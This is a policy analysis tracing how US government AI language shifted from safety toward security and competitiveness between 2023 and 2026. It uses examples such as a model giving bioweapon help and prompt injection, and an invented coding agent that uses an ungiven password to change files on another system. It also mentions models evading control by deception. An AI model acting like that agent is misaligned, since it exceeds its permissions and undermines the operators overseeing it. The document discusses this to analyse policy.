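# From AI Safety to AI Security and Competitiveness in US Government Language

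## What did safety, security and competitiveness mean in US AI policy before 2025?

US officials have used three overlapping vocabularies to discuss the risks and stakes of artificial intelligence (AI). Safety language concerns harm that AI systems cause, security language concerns attackers and hostile states, and competitiveness language describes AI policy as a contest for leadership or dominance, chiefly with China. Under President Joe Biden, the executive branch used all three, and the main federal body for testing advanced AI was called the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, under President Donald Trump, officials largely dropped the word "safety" and kept the other two vocabularies. How much changed besides the wording depends on what each term had covered before, and officials had not used the terms consistently.

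### The terms, and where they blur

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including harm that nobody intends. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers. In government usage, it also means protecting the country from hostile uses of AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

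They explain the difference between safety and security with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message. Noise may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number she computes from the message. Bob recomputes it to detect errors. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who can alter the message and compute a matching checksum. For that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks require different protections, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a self-driving car that drives well may still be open to remote hacking, and a medical model that protects patient records perfectly may still give biased diagnoses.

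Lin and colleagues recount that people who spoke of AI safety from the mid-2000s were mostly thinking of hypothetical systems far more capable than humans, and how to keep them beneficial. The field's core terms reflect that concern. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. All three belong under safety, as does bias.

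The line between safety and security is hard to apply to misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system that works as built. Judged by intent, misuse is a security problem, because somebody means harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on how to translate the two words into Chinese, repeats a rule of thumb that safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings do to the system. Applied strictly, this rule makes misuse a safety problem, because the harm falls on the system's surroundings and nobody has attacked the system. Lin and colleagues split the category. They count a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to a trusting user as a safety failure, and an attacker hiding instructions in a prompt to obtain malicious code as a security failure. Neither example covers a user who asks a dangerous question, without any trick, and gets a good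 answer.

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) officially defined AI safety and AI security. AI safety meant reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior" of AI models. AI security meant only the practices that protect AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Under these definitions, a terrorist's use of a chatbot was a matter of safety, not security. An official could later move bioweapons testing from "safety" to "security" without changing the tests.

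"Existential" had an even looser meaning. In a speech in London on November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons and, according to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), said that people often call these the existential threats of AI. Both involve people misusing AI rather than a system escaping human control. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, then asked whether it is not existential for a senior citizen to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She defined AI safety as addressing the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals and communities.

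### Three cases

Three invented cases show what each vocabulary can and cannot describe.

*The weapon.* A person with no training in biology asks a model how to make a biological weapon, and the model gives usable help.

A company tells an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, to fix a bug in a program. With no attacker involved, the agent finds a password nobody gave it, uses it to log in to another system and changes files there.

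*The loan.* A bank's lending model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another.

| Case | Safety | Security | Competitiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon | Yes, as malicious use | Yes, as a hostile use of AI | No |
| The agent | Yes, as unintended behaviour | Only by treating the agent itself as a threat | No |
| The loan | Yes, in the broad sense of 2023–24 | No | No |

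The agent's case is harder to classify. Its behaviour is a failure of alignment and a small loss of control. A security team would recognise the unauthorised login, which looks much the same in the logs whoever is behind it, and good access controls might have stopped it. But there is no adversary here for a programme focused on adversaries to identify, so security language covers the case only if officials are willing to count a misbehaving system as a threat.

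The competitiveness column is empty because that vocabulary is for comparing countries and companies and has no term for a person who comes to harm. Officials can still cite competitiveness as a reason to act or not to act. For example, they may argue that testing helps American firms because buyers trust tested products, or that it slows those firms down and helps China. Biden's officials favored the first argument. "Safety fosters innovation", Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* in May 2024.

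### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, and it remained the basis of federal AI policy until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The first of its eight guiding principles was that AI must be "safe and secure"; others concerned workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The order covered safety, security and competitiveness, but Biden used policy tools of very different strength for them.

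The strongest provisions of Biden's order applied to what the White House called dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), that are highly skilled, or could easily become so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which matches the weapon case almost word for word. The second was automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third was evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order therefore put a form of loss of control in the same class of danger as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

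Under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report to the government on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, the file of trained parameters that anyone needs in order to run the model, and how the company guarded them;
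- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report any tests they had run on bioweapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could replicate itself. Pending a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

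The reporting rules required a company to give the government the results of tests it had performed. The company did not need a licence, and the rules gave the government no power to block a model's release.

Biden used a much weaker measure for the loan case. The White House "encouraged" two financial regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their underwriting models for bias against protected groups. Biden still used forceful language on civil rights, writing that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. He also ordered the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring.

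### The AI Safety Institute

Two days after the order, during the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that its agency NIST would set up the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for emerging risks. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary for clients by the law firm Akin Gump, also listed privacy and mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks. The institute would work with its counterparts abroad, starting with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

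The strategy that Raimondo released in May 2024 had two premises: that beneficial AI depends on safety, and that safety depends on science. But the Department of Commerce acknowledged that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, lacked standardised metrics and that methods for testing it were underdeveloped. The institute's scope remained broad, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

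On August 29, 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The partners would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its UK counterpart. The testing was voluntary, but it went further than Order 14110 in one respect, because government staff would examine the models themselves instead of relying on the companies' reports.

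### Security and rivalry before 2025

National-security framing, which presents an AI risk or policy as a matter of defence, intelligence or rivalry between states, was present from the start. The full title of Order 14110 included the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which officials repeated for the next 14 months. Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. But the tone toward rivals was mild, and the White House pledged to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

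*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. In about 15 hours of hearings, 21 witnesses testified on subjects ranging from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages of the testimony by theme. Three beliefs kept coming up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that serves American values against foreign ones. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

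Some of the earlier examples resemble the language of 2025. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that China was insisting that its AI reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens open societies. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted security concerns balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, agreed that something had to be done about AI but warned senators against Chinese-style, state-driven regulation. He was already treating rivalry as a reason to regulate lightly. Some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said, "I don't think it's going to happen".

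The study is good evidence that Democrats as well as executives used this language, but poor evidence of how common it was. Leach looked for narratives that favour industry and presents selected examples without counts, so readers cannot tell whether talk of China took up one of the 15 hours or a few minutes. The claim that witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry is also doubtful. Leach counts ten of 16 witnesses as coming from industry, but the study's appendix lists 21 people, and ten of 21 is slightly under half.

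By October 2024 the White House was speaking the same way. In the memorandum with the official definitions, it warned that without action the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", which these passages do not name, and that those competitors were working hard to catch up. It made the immigration of skilled AI workers a national security priority and ordered the intelligence agencies to look for foreign threats to American AI companies. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro (2024) took the memorandum as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing "the global AI race".

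The same memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute its most specific orders. Within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests would check whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the making of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. The institute was also to test for discrimination and other threats to civil rights, but only "as appropriate" and without a deadline.

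The weapon case had a date and a named agency, while the agent case was only partly covered. The White House listed "system autonomy" among the risks to test for and acknowledged that harm could occur without malicious intent. But the specific test was for malicious behaviour, a term that poorly describes an agent that is merely overzealous about a repair job. The loan case had become marginal to the institute's testing while Biden was still in office.

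The meaning of "safety" moved further toward national security on November 20, 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it, and the other members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the fields it would test: nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, "and more". Neither discrimination nor loss of control appears by name. The taskforce's stated purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI and to keep adversaries from misusing American innovation. TRAINS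 continued to grow after the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

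## How did the White House's language change in 2025, and what reasons did officials give?

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Over the rest of the year, he and his officials made American "dominance" the aim of AI policy, kept the language of security, and mentioned safety mostly to argue against safety rules. They said that these rules protect large companies from competition, that "safety" had become a cover for censorship, that regulators were acting on speculative harms, and that China would gain from American restraint. Each argument is stronger against some parts of Biden's policy than others. All four are weakest against the tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, which had become the core of the government's testing by late 2024.

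### The orders of October 2023 and January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 in section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders together, according to notes to the US Code on the legal website CounselStack. Three days later, he issued Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of his new policy. He gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump's replacement for the second memorandum changed Biden's "responsible acquisition" of AI to "efficient acquisition".

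Both presidents began with a short statement of purpose. The table sets phrases from the two side by side.

| Subject | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI offers | "promise and peril" | "a brighter future for all Americans" |
| What could go wrong | "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", harm to workers and competition, "risks to national security" | "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" |
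| What the government should do | "mitigating its substantial risks" | "clearing a path" |
| Who matters | "government, the private sector, academia, and civil society" | "free markets, world-class research institutions, and entrepreneurial spirit" |
| Why America should lead | "for the sake of our security, economy, and society" | "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" |

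The last phrase in Trump's column comes from the one-sentence policy section that follows his purpose clause. The two presidents give similar reasons for wanting to lead, including national security, but they differ on what leading means. Biden wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that it included developing safeguards and promoting them abroad. Trump's policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Because dominance is relative to other countries, a country can increase it without making any AI system more reliable.

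"Bias" appears in both columns with different meanings. Biden listed it beside discrimination, so it covered a bank's lending model that turns down applicants from one ethnic group. Trump meant political slant in a model's answers to users, which doesn't include how a lending model treats applicants.

In Order 14179, Trump named no danger from AI except ideological bias. The words "risk" and "harm" are absent, and so is China. The word "safety" is missing too, and "safe" occurs only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. This is weaker evidence of a change, because Trump's order fills less than two pages, much of it procedural, and the purpose clause of Biden's order doesn't contain the noun "safety" either. That clause uses "safely" once and "security" three times, and safety becomes prominent only in the principles that follow.

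### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the reasons in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. In Roll Call's transcript of about 2,400 words, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he used the word "safety" five times. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". Later he said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Two more uses concerned the safety regulation that large companies ask for. Near the end, he conceded that his argument didn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

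Vance's four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He never named China, but his warning about subsidised cameras and 5G equipment was almost certainly about it.

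He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones, and compared them with AI. The comparison works for misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a bioweapon, where the danger comes from the person using the model. It doesn't work for an AI agent that finds a password and changes files nobody asked it to touch, because the agent is acting on its own, which a sword can't do.

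Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). The organisers had also moved away from emphasising safety, starting with the name "Action Summit", so his refusal was not clearly a rejection of a safety document. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had seen a leaked version of the statement. In *Emergency blog post*, he judged that Vance's one-sentence concession was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement of safety than anything in that draft. Brundage thought that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks. He inferred this by ruling out the risks that Vance had played down, and admitted that he was reading between the lines.

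### The Action Plan and the later orders

In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, under the heading "Winning the Race". It was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and must win it as it had won the space race. They argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan aimed to speed up innovation, build data centres and the power supply for them, and make American technology the basis for AI abroad.

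On the opening page of America's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. If competitiveness is part of national security in this way, officials can describe anything that slows American companies as a security risk, including tests meant to find security risks.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio called Biden's measures "dangerous" and justified revoking Order 14110 by saying it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order had required reports rather than licences, so their complaint was largely about what might have come next.

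The plan kept some language about risk. One of its three general principles was to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". It also proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But it sometimes gave words from the safety field new meanings, as when it used "alignment" in a political sense and called on the government to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

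Trump signed three AI orders on July 23, 2025. One sped up permits for data centres. It replaced an order that Biden had signed six days before leaving office, on the infrastructure needed for American "economic competitiveness" in AI, so Trump was continuing Biden's theme in this area. Another, the White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), was meant to secure "continued technological dominance" by helping companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. Every package had to include measures for "the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems". The order has no matching requirement for safety and does not contain the word.

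The third was the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Trump described diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI, as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into models. According to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet a set of "Unbiased AI Principles", the first of which is truthfulness. Fetaverse's summary, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, quotes the order's claim that DEI poses "an existential threat to reliable AI". This extended the word "existential" beyond human extinction, as Kamala Harris had done in 2023 when she applied it to a faulty algorithm.

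The July plan had proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but it also said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes how Trump's Order 14365 went further in December 2025. The order created a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge, and it linked that review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force solely to challenge such laws. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning. The administration also asked Congress to protect children, which was an appeal to prevent harm, though a much narrower one than Biden's.

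The priorities had not changed by January 2026, when Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee and summarized the Action Plan's aims as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Vance said the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for a safety rule, he said, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. As an example, he said European privacy law leaves small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, so some block European users. The economic reasoning is sound, because a legal department costs a large company little per customer, while the same expense can bankrupt a start-up.

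The strength of Vance's argument depends on whom a rule covers. The reporting duties in Biden's order fell mostly on the developers of the largest models and the owners of very large computing clusters. A graduate student or a start-up building an application on somebody else's model did not have to report anything. Vance's argument is stronger for the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which could have covered smaller developers. But in the same order, all of which Trump revoked, the White House had also told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors.

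Brundage shared the worry about industry capture and said he left OpenAI partly to gain more credibility on policy. But he had two answers to Vance. First, many people outside the big companies were giving the same warnings, including the contributors to an international scientific report that seemed well protected from industry influence. Second, some company leaders kept raising the alarm about catastrophic risks even though they had little to gain from it under Trump. The second answer is weaker, because warning of enormous dangers can also be a way to advertise how powerful a product is.

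The argument is also hard to reconcile with the goal of dominance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed with Vance about European regulation. But its *What Vance Left Unsaid in Paris* (2025) argued that he had left out an important point: American leadership in AI "hinges on Big Tech leadership", as the full title puts it. The administration acted more in line with ITIF's view than with Vance's. In early 2025, it publicly backed a $500 billion investment led by OpenAI (Pérez-Urbina, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, 2025).

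### Was "safety" a cover for censorship?

Vance pointed to image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He said governments, businesses and nonprofits had been using AI to advance unpopular social agendas. He connected this with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to police what he called "so-called misinformation". The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, linked censorship to safety more directly than Vance had, reporting his view that excessive risk-aversion "fuels ideological censorship". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar complaint about censorship when he renamed the AI Safety Institute in June.

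The argument has a basis in Biden's policy. His officials had covered discrimination and disinformation in the same documents as bioweapons, and Harris had insisted that AI safety meant the "full spectrum" of risk. People who distrusted the government's judgement about disinformation had reason to distrust an institute that might be asked to apply it. Order 14110 also committed the government to "advancing equity and civil rights", which many Republicans regard as a political programme.

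The examples don't support the conclusion, though. The odd pictures of Washington came from a company's product decisions, and Vance cited no federal safety rule that had required them. Checking whether a model can help someone make nerve gas isn't ideological either. Vance himself said that keeping a predator away from a child online is quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion. By the same reasoning, officials could have dropped the work on disinformation and kept the name and the tests.

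Trump's remedy, Order 14319, also gave the government some influence over models' answers, since officials decide whether a model is truthful and neutral enough for an agency to buy. This power is limited because a company may sell a different model to everyone else. But federal contracts are valuable, so companies have a reason to build one model that meets the government's requirements.

### Should speculative harms slow a useful technology?

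Vance said that policymakers at technology conferences tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse". He compared AI to the steam engine and said that a new industrial revolution would never come if overregulation deterred inventors from taking risks. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a new technology until its makers show it is safe. R Street instead favors "permissionless innovation", in which people may build what they like and the law deals with harm when it appears.

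Sacks made the most specific version of this argument. In an August 2025 post on X, he wrote that the "doomer" narratives, meaning predictions that AI would lead to catastrophe, had been wrong. He described them as predictions that one leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths.

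The close competition Sacks described is evidence against one forecast, that a single company will pull far ahead of its rivals. It has little bearing on the dangers described in Order 14110. A model's ability to help with a bioweapon, or an agent's ability to evade human control, doesn't depend on whether rival systems can do the same. If several models can help with a bioweapon, a terrorist has more ways to get help. Sacks was also describing the market at one moment, and companies can compete closely while all of them progress very rapidly.

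A more basic problem with the argument is that people find out whether a harm is speculative by testing for it. Trump reduced companies' paperwork when he ended the duty to report test results, but the government lost some of its evidence about which fears were well founded. The argument is much stronger against rules that impose heavy duties before anyone has shown a danger. Even Brundage, who thought some safety rules were less onerous than critics believed, shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucratic processes and broad scope. But Vance did not estimate how much any American safety rule had slowed anyone down.

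Later events have made the word "speculative" less apt. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model in June 2026 after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards.

### Would China gain from American restraint?

Finally, officials argued that AI leadership brings lasting economic and military power, and that safety rules slow the country that adopts them. Because China won't slow down, they said, American restraint would hand the lead to a hostile government. A version of this argument had already come up in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024.

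DeepSeek made the second and third steps more persuasive. The Chinese company released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Order 14110. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and anyone could download it. On January 27, as American technology shares fell sharply, Trump said the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. By the Paris summit, DeepSeek's chatbot had also raised security concerns in the United States, PBS reported.

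DeepSeek can't explain the revocation, however, because the Republican Party had already promised it in its July 2024 platform, where it accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump also signed Order 14179 four days before the fall in share prices. R1 did weaken the assumption that the United States was far enough ahead to exercise some caution. After January, officials who already opposed safety rules could point to a Chinese product that people had on their phones.

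The second step is the weakest. Some safety rules, such as a long compulsory wait before release, would slow a company down a great deal, but a duty to report existing test results would not. Some of Biden's rules even protected the American lead, because companies had to tell the government how they guarded their model weights. If a foreign intelligence service can copy those weights, it quickly gets the benefit of years of American work, and the United States gains very little from having moved fast. Brundage said that nobody except China and Russia wants those countries to steal American AI. Vance promised to prevent such theft, but the reporting duty that would have shown him how well companies were defended had lapsed three weeks before.

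The argument also depends on China being less restrained than it was. PBS described Beijing as pushing for control at home while promoting open models abroad and seeking a role in writing global rules. The domestic controls may serve the Communist Party more than the public, but they still constrain Chinese developers.

The comparison with the space race is also imperfect because both sides in that race could see where the finish was. The Action Plan measures success by the size of a country's AI ecosystem, but it gives no point at which America would have won and could be more careful. Without one, the argument against restraint applies as well in any later year as it did in 2025.

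### From safety to action among AI executives

Business leaders were changing their language as well. Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at Cambridge, studied 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina describes a period of debate about long-term safety and ethics after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, followed by a powerful reaction in favour of speed and competition with China. The researcher calls this the move "from safety to action" and cites Vance's opening lines in Paris as its clearest expression.

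The study's main subject is what Pérez-Urbina calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. From a list of 19 people with power over AI companies and investment, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most and most often on the subject, and took two texts from each. Sentences received codes for the beliefs they expressed, such as "technology drives progress", and for the way they dealt with concerns, such as dismissing them or proposing a solution that isn't technological. Pérez-Urbina then counted the codes per 1,000 words, gave the more central beliefs and more forceful responses double weight, and calculated two scores:

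- adherence, which is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it;
- balance, which is the smaller of those totals divided by their sum, and runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences in which technology drives progress, each with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, each with a weight of one. Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points for the doctrine. If the author's responses to concerns add 2 more, and other sentences add 5 points against it, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / 15, or about 0.33.

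Adherence rose between the first and second text for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. For example, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In February 2025 he wrote that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts". The investor Vinod Khosla wrote a neutral text in 2017 and a strongly favourable one in 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, moved the other way after ChatGPT's launch.

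In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged some risk and then justified it, managed it or offered more technology as the cure. In the other, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged none. Vance similarly conceded in Paris that safety concerns remain, then added "but focus matters".

These results also bear on Vance's claim that incumbents were the ones demanding regulation. According to Pérez-Urbina, 18 of the 19 people on the original list did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and many of them soon played down the concerns behind it. A person can oppose a pause and still want rules, as Pichai did in 2020, but large companies were no longer united behind safety regulation by the time Vance made his claim.

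The study is a weak measure of the move from safety to action. Its scores track enthusiasm for technology, so an author's score can rise even if that author discusses safety just as often. With two texts per person, the occasion can affect the score more than the year does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, scored far against the doctrine in 2023 and much less so in 2024, but the first text was his remarks to the British government's AI Safety Summit and the second was an essay on the good that AI could do. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience rather than a change of mind. The study also leaves out speeches and social media posts, and therefore Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

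The study can show even less about causes. Pérez-Urbina suggests several: technical breakthroughs, commercial pressure, rivalry with China sharpened by DeepSeek, Trump's election, and a backlash against the safety debate itself. The study can't separate them, and Pérez-Urbina says it doesn't establish any causal link between what executives write and what happens in society. But the White House's new language can't have started the executives' shift, which was already well under way. Only one of the 14 texts, Pichai's of February 2025, appeared after Trump took office. The executives may have persuaded his officials, or both groups may have been responding to the same competition and fear of China.

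## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation?

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and continued what had become the institute's main work by late 2024, which was making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick removed safety from its stated purpose and left out any mention of discrimination. He also added new tasks, including assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

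### The months before the renaming

When Trump revoked Order 14110 in January, the institute stayed in place but lost the policy it existed to serve. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had stepped down at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the AI Safety Institute, announced in early February that she was leaving. Axios (2025) reported that the safety institute's employees were not invited to the Paris summit where Vance spoke.

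On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) put that at about one in seven of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year, and that included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* put the planned number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of NIST's semiconductor subsidy programme.

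The administration was firing probationary employees across the government, which is a reason to doubt that officials were singling out AI safety. Axios left open whether they targeted the institute because of its subject or because its staff were the easiest to dismiss.

The institute's defenders spoke mostly about rivalry and weapons. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks.

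There were signs that the institute might be renamed instead of closed. At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. As Meyer recounts, he wanted a "light-touch model" like the government's approach to cybersecurity, with American standards that the rest of the world would follow. In February, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he would reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lawmakers from both parties had backed such a change before. The idea of dropping "safety" from the name therefore came from Congress as well as the White House, though Obernolte's version included "reliability," which refers to systems working as intended.

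### What NIST asked of its research partners

The institute did much of its outside research through a consortium of more than 280 organisations, which NIST founded in November 2023. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST. Biometric Update reported that in early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised agreement without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The earlier version had strongly encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, particularly related to gender, race, age and economic inequality.

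NIST's own lists of the expertise it wants from members are consistent with this report, and they show that more terms disappeared later, if not at the same time. In the founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), there were 17 areas of expertise. A list that NIST updated in October 2026 has 11. Ten areas carried over, including measurement, governance, and "explainability and interpretability", which concern how a model arrives at its outputs. The seven missing areas are:

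- AI safety
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- trustworthy AI
- red teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it.

The only new area is security vulnerabilities. NIST created the later page in December 2025, so the two lists can't show which terms were already gone in March.

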